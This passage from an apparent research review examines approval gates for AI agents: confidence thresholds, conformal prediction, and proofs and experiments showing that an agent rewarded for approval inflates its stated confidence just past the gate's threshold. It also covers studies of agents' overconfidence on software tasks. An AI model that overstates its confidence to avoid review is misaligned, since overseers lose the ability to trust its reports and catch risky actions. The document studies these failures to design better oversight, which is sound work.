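*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes using fixed rules together with an agent's confidence to decide when a person must review its work in drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in production, the agent could draft the first summary alone, but a person would have to confirm a severity rating that triggers a mandatory report to the authorities. High uncertainty would send a case to a person even if the agent could normally handle it alone, but high confidence would not necessarily remove a mandatory review.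 The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

Irreversibility also affects when an agent should ask. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that handing over is most valuable before an irreversible step, because that step can rule out every good way to continue. A coding agent that finds a powerful access token should ask before using it, since a reviewer who sees only the finished job may be too late to prevent harm. But waiting a step longer might produce evidence that makes the question unnecessary. The survey treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent weighs the value of more evidence against the risk of acting too soon.

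When the record is short, the gate should compare the threshold with a lower bound on reliability rather than the mean. The mean, which the cost formula seems to require, is right for a single action because the expected loss depends on nothing else. But a gate uses the same estimate repeatedly, and most failures go unrecorded once review stops, so a lucky start can leave the estimate too high for a long time.

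Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the trust model uses the Beta model with a uniform prior. The mean reaches 0.95 after 18 successes in a row, while the 5% lower bound reaches it after 58. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 15% chance of starting with 18 straight successes, but only a 0.2% chance of starting with 58. Using the lower bound therefore requires 40 more reviews, which cost $200. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy, applies the same standard to a whole approval policy, requiring the lower bound to reach the target on cases that were not used to choose the policy.

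### Acting, asking or doing nothing

With one threshold, an agent either acts or waits for approval. Some office agents of the 1990s used two thresholds, which gave them a third option. Pattie Maes's article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) described agents at MIT that learned to handle a user's email and calendar. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) explained how they worked. The user chose a "do-it" threshold and a lower "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence reached the do-it threshold, the agent acted and listed the action for the user to check later. If its confidence was between the two, the agent suggested the action. Below the tell-me threshold, it consulted other users' agents, and if that didn't raise its confidence enough, it did nothing.

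*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), an earlier paper on the same design, explains how the agent calculated its confidence. The agent stored each situation along with what the user did, then compared each new situation with the few most similar ones in memory. Confidence was high if there were plenty of close matches and they had all led to the same action. Users set both thresholds separately for each type of action, so they could require more confidence for actions harder to reverse.

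This confidence score ran from 0 to 1 but wasn't a probability of success. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing users a chart of the agent's right and wrong predictions, plotted by confidence, to help them choose thresholds. In tests with simulated users, seven calendar agents learned to assign high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of their wrong ones. The scores therefore discriminated well between right and wrong predictions, which is enough when a user sets thresholds by looking at the record.

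Fleming and Cohen describe a case that the two thresholds handle badly. An agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages headed "Hockey pool" in another. Then David Fleming sends a message headed "Hockey pool". Of the four most similar past messages, two went into each folder, and all four are about equally similar to the new one. Maes and Kozierok's formula gives a confidence of about 0.04 for these four messages. The agent would therefore probably do nothing, even though one question would settle which folder to use.

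Fleming and Cohen therefore added a "bother" threshold. When two actions have similar scores, their agent computes how worthwhile a question would be, based partly on how important the actions are and how often it has recently interrupted the user. If the result is above the threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it can put the question in a box for the user to open at a convenient time.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived such thresholds from costs and benefits. Horvitz's example was Lookout, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, so the uncertainty was about the user's wishes and not about whether the action would work. The reasoning is the same for both. Each possible outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the system picks the option with the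 highest expected utility. With invented utilities:

| Option | User wants a meeting scheduled | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants a meeting scheduled, the expected utility is *p* for acting, 0.5 + 0.3*p* for asking and 0.7 − 0.4*p* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.29, asking is best between 0.29 and 0.71, and acting is best above 0.71. If the system couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.5.

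These thresholds shift with the user's situation, because a needless question is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work. If the utility of a needless question falls from 0.5 to 0.3, asking is best only between 0.44 and 0.60, and if it falls to 0.1, asking is never best. Horvitz also recommends doing less when unsure. When Lookout couldn't determine the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A coding agent could similarly rename a database that appears unused and postpone deleting it.

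Lookout let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that thresholds set by hand still imply utilities. Working out those utilities is a useful way to check an approval gate. For example, if a company lets an agent delete live data without review at 90% reliability, and a review costs $5 and catches every failure, the company is acting as if losing the data would cost $50.

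### The reliability of the combined system

What matters to the company is how well the agent and the reviewer do together. Chatrath and colleagues give the reliability of the combined system as

coverage × success rate of accepted actions + (1 − coverage) × success rate after review

Coverage is the share of actions that go ahead without review. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate accepts 700, of which 97% succeed. Without review, the other 300 would succeed 80% of the time. A reviewer fixes half of the 60 that would fail, which raises the success rate for those 300 to 90%. The combined reliability is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.90, or 0.949, compared with 0.919 for the agent alone.

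At $5 a review and $200 a failure, the 300 reviews cost $1,500 and prevent $6,000 of losses. Reviewing the other 700 actions too would raise the combined reliability to about 0.96, but it would cost another $3,500 and prevent only about $2,100 of losses, assuming the reviewer again catches half the failures.

The success rate after review is easy to overestimate because the gate holds actions that look doubtful, and these may be harder than average. A reviewer may get 98% of ordinary actions right, but using that figure here would give a combined reliability of 0.973, which may be too high. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the success rate after review can also change with the threshold, because the threshold determines which cases the reviewer sees.

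Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the agent's confidence is informative, also lowers the failure rate among accepted actions. A risk-coverage curve plots that failure rate against coverage, and it is roughly flat if confidence carries no information. The curves for agents A and B from the earlier table meet at 100% coverage and a 30% failure rate. Accepting only the actions in which B has 90% confidence gives 70% coverage and no failures. Accepting only those in which A has 80% confidence gives 50% coverage and a 20% failure rate. If a reviewer fixes every failure in the changes they review, reaching 95% combined reliability requires reviewing three of B's ten changes and all ten of A's.

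The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. An agent that rarely fails has a small area even if its confidence is useless, so Chatrath and colleagues also report the AUROC. The area also averages over levels of coverage that nobody would choose. Someone setting up a gate needs to know how much coverage the agent can have at an acceptable failure rate, and can read that off the curve.

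### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

Another approach is to choose a success rate first, then find the threshold that achieves it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this for robots that plan with a language model, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model lists four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for an option not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The system uses the probabilities the model assigns to the five letters as its confidence, rather than a percentage the model states.

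The method needs a calibration set, which in these experiments was 400 scenarios with the correct option labelled. For each scenario, it computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. It then sorts the scores from low to high. For a target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st score, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2 in a new scenario. When only one option is left, the robot carries it out. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose.

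The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The robot keeps the correct option if the score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets.

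The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In tests set in an office kitchen, Google's PaLM 2 chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, also chose a correct plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee covers the plan but not whether the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot using PaLM 2 completed 76% of its tasks. Without any help, it chose a correct plan 62% of the time and completed 51% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always helps correctly.

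More importantly for an approval gate, conformal prediction guarantees a success rate for the robot and the person together, but not for the actions the robot takes without asking. With an 85% target, up to 15% of cases may fail. If all of those failures were among the 33% of cases where the robot acts alone, it would be wrong in almost half of those cases. The method also counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or a can in the wrong recycling bin.

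Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. Lin, Lan and colleagues explain that if each step has its own guarantee, the risks can add up. Ten steps with a 5% risk each could have a total risk of 50%. Ren and colleagues instead calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each task by the step where the model gave the correct option its lowest probability. They tested this, with a target of 75%, on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes. The plans were correct in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

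The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar equipment, where the model gives the correct option a probability below 0.2 in 40% of cases. The robot would leave out the correct option in those cases, and its success rate would fall to 60% or less. It might not ask for help more often, because the model could be just as confident in the wrong options. A new version of the model or a different type of task could break the guarantee in the same way.

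A partial remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meanings of old and new prompts. The method needs enough new prompts to estimate how the two groups differ, but it doesn't need correct answers for them. When the difference is severe, the method may keep more options, which for a robot would mean asking for help more often.

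## Proofs about when stated confidence misleads

Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that an agent's confidence may be badly scaled but doesn't react to the approval gate. If training rewards an agent for getting its actions approved, the gate can change what the agent reports. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent sometimes does best by overstating its confidence, even when training also rewards accuracy. A separate proof shows that on long tasks, an agent can be right about its chances at every step and still give a badly wrong picture of the whole task.

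### Scores that reward honesty

A short calculation shows why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest reports. Suppose an agent has a true chance *p* of success and reports *r*. Its squared error is (1 − *r*)² if it succeeds and *r*² if it fails, so the average is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what the agent reports, and the term before it is smallest when *r* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 90%. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 overstatement.

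Some sensible-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty is the plain gap between the report and the outcome, the same agent receives an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training on that penalty would teach it to report 100% whenever success is more likely than failure.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) analyses training in which a language model earns a fixed reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty from a proper scoring rule. The reward for correctness doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A reward for approval can change this, because approval depends on the stated confidence.

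### How a reward for approval changes the best report

In the model that Lovén and colleagues use, the agent's payoff is

−*w* (*r* − *p*)² + *A* *q*(*r*)

Here *w* is the weight on calibration, *q*(*r*) is the probability that the gate approves a report of *r*, and *A* is the approval stake, meaning what approval is worth to the agent. (The formula leaves out *p*(1 − *p*), which no report can change.)

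When a gate's approval probability rises smoothly with reported confidence *r*, the agent's payoff changes with *r* at the rate −2*w*(*r* − *p*) + *A* *q*′(*r*), where *q*′ is the slope of the gate. The first term, which comes from calibration, is zero at the honest report *r* = *p*, so if the gate slopes upward there, the agent gains by reporting slightly more confidence than it has. Honesty is best for every possible *p* only if the gate is flat, which means it approves all reports with the same probability and screens nothing. An appendix to the paper extends the proof to all strictly proper scoring rules, so replacing the Brier score with another such rule doesn't help.

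Setting the rate to zero gives the size of the overstatement, *A* *q*′(*r*) / (2*w*). If the gate approves actions with a probability equal to the reported confidence, the slope *q*′(*r*) is 1. With a stake of 0.1 and a calibration weight of 1, the agent then overstates its confidence by five percentage points on every task, until the reported confidence reaches 100%. A company that knew this could subtract five points. But this gate would approve more than half of the actions that have only a 50% chance of success, so few companies would want it.

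Most approval gates have a sharp threshold. Suppose it is 90%, with the same stake and weight. The best dishonest report is exactly 90%, because a higher one would be less accurate and gain nothing more.

| True chance of success | Payoff from an honest report | Payoff from reporting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.06 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.0975 |

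The agent gains from inflating its confidence when the stake is greater than the accuracy it gives up, or 0.1 > (0.9 − *p*)². This is true whenever its real chance, *p*, is between about 0.58 and 0.9. Above 0.9, it has no need to inflate.

Every inflated report is exactly 90%. If true chances of success are spread evenly, actions reported at exactly 90% succeed about 74% of the time. A trust model that recalibrates from the track record would learn to convert a reported 90% to 74%, which is correct on average. But recalibration can't restore the discrimination that inflation removes, because the agent reports 90% for both an action with a 60% chance and one with an 89% chance.

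### Catching it, or allowing for it

A company can check for inflated confidence by comparing stated confidence with outcomes. Lovén and colleagues show that 2 ln(1/α)/Δ² outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of Δ, where α is the acceptable rate of both false alarms and misses. With error rates of 5%, that is about 600 outcomes for a 10-point overstatement and about 2,400 for a five-point one.

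This bound is cautious because it holds for any success rate. A standard approximation suggests that roughly 130 outcomes would be enough to tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one. But the paper proves that detecting an overstatement half as large unavoidably takes roughly four times as much evidence, at least for reports that aren't close to 0% or 100%. If auditors check only 5% of unreviewed actions, collecting 130 outcomes takes about 2,600 actions, and collecting 600 takes 12,000.

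The company could also raise the threshold to allow for inflated reports. If it wants to approve only actions with at least a 90% chance of success, and the approval stake is 0.0025, an agent will overstate its confidence by at most five points, the square root of 0.0025. The company can then set the threshold at 0.95. An agent with a 92% chance will report 95% and get approval, but one with an 88% chance would have to overstate by seven points, so it won't. Some reports are still dishonest, but the company approves exactly the actions that meet its 90% standard.

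*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) calls this raised threshold a reserve and proves that it sorts agents correctly under every strictly proper score whenever perfect sorting is possible. With the larger stake of 0.1, perfect sorting is impossible because the threshold would have to be 0.9 + 0.316, and nobody can report more than 100%. Even if the gate required a report of 100%, every action with a true chance above about 68% would get through. The company would have to give calibration more weight, and raising that weight from 1 to 40 lowers the threshold to 0.95.

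That repair requires the company to know how much approval is worth to the agent compared with accuracy, and the stake to be about the same for every task. If an action carries a stake of 0.01 but the company assumed 0.0025, an agent with an 86% chance of success will gain from reporting 95%.

### The trilemma

The paper's main theorem states that no agent can be maximally helpful, calibrated and fully autonomous at once if, for some tasks, the best action's chance of success is below the threshold. An agent is maximally helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, calibrated if it reports the true chance of success for each action, and fully autonomous if the gate approves everything it proposes.

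Suppose the best way to fix a database has a 70% chance of working, and the gate requires 90% confidence before an agent can act alone. A helpful, calibrated agent proposes that fix and reports 70%, so the gate holds it and the agent isn't fully autonomous. If 20% of tasks are like this, such an agent can act alone on at most 80% of tasks.

An agent can have any two of the properties. If it gives up autonomy, it proposes the best fix, reports 70% confidence and waits for approval. If it gives up calibration, it proposes the same fix but reports 90%. It can also stay calibrated and autonomous by doing something less useful, such as copying the database instead of repairing it, because it has a 97% chance of making the copy correctly.

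This proof holds regardless of what the agent wants or how it was trained, but it shows only that an honest agent can't pass a gate meant to stop actions like the one it proposes. That result is hardly concerning on its own. The payoff calculation is more worrying because it predicts that, under some rewards, the agent will give up honesty to keep its autonomy. However, this prediction assumes the action is fixed. An agent that can choose its action might get a higher payoff by proposing something safer and reporting truthfully, and the analysis of the best threshold omits this possibility.

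### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested the payoff calculation without training a model. They used Best-of-N selection, in which a model answers the same question *N* times and a formula picks one answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 100 questions (40 on arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 on coding) 32 times for each of five random seeds, giving 16,000 answers. The formula gave each answer a Brier penalty, based on whether it was actually correct, and a bonus if its confidence reached the threshold. The researchers tested 540 configurations, combining six values of *N* from 1 to 32, six bonuses from zero to four times the calibration weight, three thresholds and the five seeds.

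Without a bonus, picking the best of 32 answers instead of taking a single one halved the average Brier score, from about 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest bonus, the score was 0.39, which is 41% worse than without one. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold. On the 72 questions where the model's success rate was below the threshold of 0.7, 66% of the answers that the formula picked had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when there was only one answer to pick. Random picks from the 32 answers also gave 19%, so the clustering came from the formula.

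The experiment gave the same results for all five hypotheses on two more open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, though the tendency for inflation to grow with the bonus was weaker on both. One hypothesis, that there would be more inflation on questions below the threshold than on the others, is a poor test of the theory because random picks showed the same contrast. The contrast comes from the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions.

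The formula rewarded confidence above the threshold, so some inflation was almost certain as long as the 32 answers differed in confidence. The experiment shows that they differ enough for the effect to be large, but it doesn't show that training would teach a model to inflate. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to the pieces of its own answer. They had first tried stated confidence, but 93% of the selected answers came with a confidence of 100% and the rest with 95%, which left almost nothing to measure.

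Training could keep an honest agent honest or push it to misreport its confidence. Suppose there is a sharp threshold at 90% and the true chance is 70%. Raising the report from 70% to 71% leaves the agent slightly worse off, because the report is still below the threshold, so training that makes only small adjustments could leave the agent honest. But if the agent's reports vary between attempts, some will clear the threshold by chance and be rewarded. The paper proves that when this variation is symmetric and roughly bell-shaped, gradient training raises an honest agent's average report. It also gives cases with lopsided variation in which training leaves the average unchanged or lowers it.

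### Ways out of the conflict

Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to keep an agent helpful and honest by giving up some of its autonomy. In one, which they call commitment, the company lists in advance the actions that the agent may take alone. The agent must hand all other actions, and any listed action whose chance of success is below the threshold, to a trusted delegate, which could be a person or a stronger system. If the delegate can carry out the best action as well as the agent can, only autonomy is lost.

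A company can easily block actions that aren't on the list, but it can't see the true chance of success, and an agent with a 70% chance on a listed action still gains from reporting 90%. The proof assumes that some technology prevents this misreporting, as the paper acknowledges. Without that technology, commitment only sets a fixed limit on what the agent may do, which is useful but doesn't make its stated confidence more honest.

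The alternative is role separation, in which a second model, the critic, states the confidence. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, so approvals don't increase its reward. This is more practical, and trust models already do a version of it. A recalibration curve fitted to the track record is a very simple critic, although its main input is the agent's own report. A better critic would look at the proposed action and the state of the system.

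The proof requires the critic to have as much information about the chance of success as the agent does. If the critic's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.01, but many actions near the gate's threshold end up on the wrong side. Halving the typical error removes three-quarters of the added penalty but only about half of the wrong approvals. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that a critic is safe to use in a gate. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps choosing the best action. If training still rewards the agent for getting approval, it may learn to write explanations that make the critic overconfident.

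Changing the reward might work better than either. In the paper's model, approval is never bad for the agent, and its value comes from the task, which the company doesn't control. For a trained model, the developer sets the reward. Suppose the reward is 0.1 for an approved action that succeeds and −0.9 for one that fails. The expected reward for approval is then 0.1*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.9. This is negative for every action below the 90% threshold, so the agent has no reason to inflate its confidence to get such an action approved. The trilemma still holds, because the gate still stops an honest agent's riskier proposals.

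However, someone has to find the failures. If half of them go unnoticed and count as successes, approval yields an expected gain for any action with a true chance of success above 80%. An action with exactly an 80% chance would be logged as a success 90% of the time, so even an agent that predicted the log perfectly would report 90%.

### Whether anyone rewards agents for approval

The inflation result applies only to agents rewarded for getting approval. Lovén and colleagues say the trilemma doesn't cover the usual methods of training on human preferences, because those methods contain no calibration term. Models trained that way can still be overconfident, since human raters tend to prefer confident answers and nothing in the training corrects for this. The trilemma applies once a developer adds a proper scoring rule to such training. The paper argues that the field is moving in that direction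 and gives examples of agents that might report confidence before acting, but it doesn't identify a deployed agent trained with rewards for both calibration and approval.

A gate that a company installs after training doesn't create an incentive to overstate confidence, because the gate's decisions don't change the model's weights. Later training still could. A developer might train the next version on logs of completed tasks, which leave out actions that a reviewer blocked. It might give no reward in training whenever the agent stops to ask for help, or pick the version that interrupts users least. Any of these could plausibly happen without anyone intending to reward overconfidence. A developer that wants to use stated confidence in a gate should avoid these practices, and a company that buys an agent should ask about them, since it can't detect them from the agent's reports alone.

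The model also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success. The paper treats this as a simplification, since training can raise the agent's reported confidence without the agent calculating anything. But if an agent has little idea of its chances, its reports will mislead the gate even after the incentive to inflate them is removed.

The other is that every report gets a score. If auditors check only 5% of actions and don't change the penalty, the effective weight on calibration falls from 1 to 0.05. The average penalty for claiming 90% on an action that is certain to fail is then about 0.04, less than the approval stake of 0.1, so the agent gains from inflating every report below the threshold. Making the penalty 20 times larger for audited actions restores the original balance. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) shows a related problem when agents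 report their own competence and receive a grade. If unchecked agents are graded at their report plus a constant and checked agents get a proper score, honesty is the best policy only when the grader checks everyone.

### Calibration on average

The trilemma defines calibration strictly, requiring each report to match the true chance of success for that particular action. The usual definition, which expected calibration error measures, requires only that, for example, 90% of the actions reported at 90% succeed. Lovén and colleagues point out that their impossibility result does not hold under this weaker definition.

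Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success on 80% of its tasks and a 60% chance on the other 20%. Its overall success rate is about 91%, so if it reports 91% confidence every time, it is calibrated on average. It can still choose the best action on every task, and a gate with a 90% threshold will approve every action. The agent is then helpful, calibrated and autonomous, but the gate has approved all the actions with a 60% chance of success, and the agent's reports don't show which ones those are.

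Measuring discrimination can expose the problem, though a calibration audit can't. Sorting by task type can also expose it, if the risky actions belong to recognisable types.

Testing the stricter definition directly is much harder. In their experiment, the researchers estimated the true chance on each question by having the model answer it 20 more times. A one-off action, such as deleting a live database, can't be repeated this way. It has a single outcome, and a report of 60% is consistent with both success and failure. A company can therefore enforce calibration on average and check discrimination, but it can rarely confirm that a particular report was honest.

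### From single steps to whole tasks

Stated confidence can mislead on a long task even when the agent has no reason to inflate it. Suppose an agent moves a database to a new server in 20 steps. It states 98% confidence in each step, and each step does succeed 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and any failure ruins the move, the chance that the whole move succeeds is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A gate that requires 95% confidence in each step would still let all 20 through. For the whole task to have a 95% chance of success, each step would need to be 99.74% reliable, and it takes about 1,170 successes without a failure to support that claim.

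This also affects when a review is worth its price. At the earlier prices of $5 for a review and $200 for a failure, a single step has an expected loss of $4, so reviewing it isn't worthwhile. The whole move has an expected loss of about $66, so one $5 review of the plan would pay for itself if it caught 8% of the failures.

The figure of 0.67 assumes that the steps are independent, which stated confidence in single steps can't confirm. Lin, Lan and colleagues prove this with a coin toss. An agent has two steps that each succeed half the time, so its report of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the reports gives 25%, but the task's actual chance of success is 50% if both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, and zero if step 1 needs heads and step 2 needs tails.

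For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, which is positive if they tend to succeed or fail together. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a joint chance of 0.81 if they are independent and 0.855 if the correlation is 0.5. With perfect correlation it is 0.90. It can't be lower than 0.80, because even if the two steps never fail together, they spoil at most 20% of tasks between them.

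The range is much wider for the 20-step move, where the same calibrated reports of 98% per step are consistent with any chance of success from 60% to 98%. The chance is 98% if the only danger is a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood the request, which would ruin every step. It is 60% if each step has its own 2% chance of failing and no two steps ever fail in the same move.

Multiplication gives the exact chance that the whole task succeeds if each step's chance is calculated assuming that all earlier steps succeeded. In the coin example, the second step's chance is then 100% or 0%, not 50%. An agent would have to estimate these conditional chances, often without knowing whether its earlier steps succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues also give a limit on how far the product of the steps' separate chances can be from the truth. For 20 steps that each succeed about 90% of the time, this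 limit exceeds 100 percentage points, and so is useless, once the correlation between each step's success and the success of all earlier steps reaches about 0.13.

Overconfidence at each step adds a different error, which often works in the opposite direction. If the agent states 98% but each step really succeeds 95% of the time, independent steps give the move a 36% chance, not 67%. An overstatement of three points has become one of 31. Steps that tend to succeed together make the simple product too low, while overconfidence makes it too high. The two can partly cancel, so a product that happens to match the overall success rate isn't evidence that either error is small. (In their own measurements, Lin, Lan and colleagues found that either error can be substantial, depending on the task.)

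All of this assumes that no failure can be repaired, but many agents retry failed commands. If the agent repairs half of its failures at each step, the move's chance of success rises from 67% to about 82%.

The arithmetic also depends on what counts as a successful step. A log usually records whether a step did its own job, such as copying a table. One could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still be completed afterwards. This removes the contradiction in the coin example. When the coin lands heads, step 1 counts as a failure even though it did its own job, because step 2 can no longer succeed. But nobody can observe whether the task can still be completed while the agent is working, and estimating this is as hard as estimating the chance that the whole task succeeds.

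A gate for long tasks should therefore use an estimate for the whole task and check it against whole-task outcomes. That makes the track record much shorter, because 50 moves of 20 steps each give 1,000 step outcomes but only 50 whole-task outcomes.

Lin, Lan and colleagues add that whole-task confidence should be calibrated separately at each point in the task. Suppose an agent reports a 70% chance of success at both step 1 and step 15. Of all the tasks it starts, 80% succeed, but some finish early, and only 60% of those that reach step 15 succeed. If equal numbers of reports from the two steps are pooled, the agent looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is too cautious at step 1 and overconfident at step 15, which may be the last point where a gate can stop an irreversible action.

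## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

The proofs about inflated confidence assume that an agent knows its true chance of success. Researchers test this by asking an agent for its probability of success and comparing the answer with the result, usually on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. In most of these tests, agents gained nothing by giving a high probability, so the incentive to get past an approval gate doesn't explain the errors in their estimates.

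### Forecasts for real software problems

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. The tasks require changes to 107 lines across four files on average. A solution succeeds if it passes the benchmark's tests. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read and search the code but couldn't run anything.

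Before the work, the estimating copy saw only the task and the existing code. After the work, it also saw the finished code change (the patch). In another version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimate in each case, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
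|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average is far too high. An approval gate with a 70% threshold would have let through 72% of the failed patches if it had used the ordinary estimates made after the work.

The AUROC values are low, but the sample is too small to estimate them precisely. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the results fit both a useless signal and a moderately helpful one.

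Oddly, for all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at ranking tasks by chance of success than estimates made after it, though no difference was statistically significant. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early estimate was 45%, because the setting's exact name was hard to know without outside documentation. The estimate rose to 82% after the model looked at a plausible patch, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch distracts from how hard the task is.

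A trust model would have done better without any of these estimates. Using each model's overall success rate for every patch gives a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The best scores from the models' own estimates were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. (This flatters the track record a little, since a real trust model would have to take the success rate from earlier tasks.)

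### Asking for bugs

Asking an agent to look for bugs can help it predict whether a patch will succeed. One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a line so that searches would fetch an extra identifier. In an ordinary review, the agent gave the patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. When asked to look for bugs, the agent found another function that would drop the identifier before anyone saw it, and its estimate was 25%.

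Across all the tasks, the request for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still much less than the cost of a person's time.

But when most patches fail, any general pessimism improves calibration. To test whether the bug search helped the model tell good patches from bad, Kaddour and colleagues compared its effect on each. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed, so the search made the model more pessimistic but barely better at telling them apart. Platt scaling, the curve-fitting correction described earlier, reduced the error of the model's ordinary estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model was asked to look for bugs. But those ordinary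 estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, only slightly better than chance, so the corrected estimates were probably close to 35% for nearly every patch.

Results for the other two models were more promising, because their estimates fell more on failures than on successes, as a gate requires. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. With 100 tasks, however, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

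Polling several models would have given mostly wrong predictions. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same result, pass or fail, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

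### What experience changes

None of these estimates drew on the model's past results. A trust model could show an agent its own track record to try to improve its forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested roughly this approach.

The researchers began with 1,140 short Python tasks, each of which a model solves in a single response. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each task, then attempted it separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than random guessing would. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

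The next experiment presented the tasks as contracts. A model was offered nine in a row, and for each one it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution to an accepted contract earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. The model could see its earlier decisions, their results and its running profit. Half of the contracts were tasks that the models could solve and half were tasks that they couldn't, so accepting every contract would break even on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

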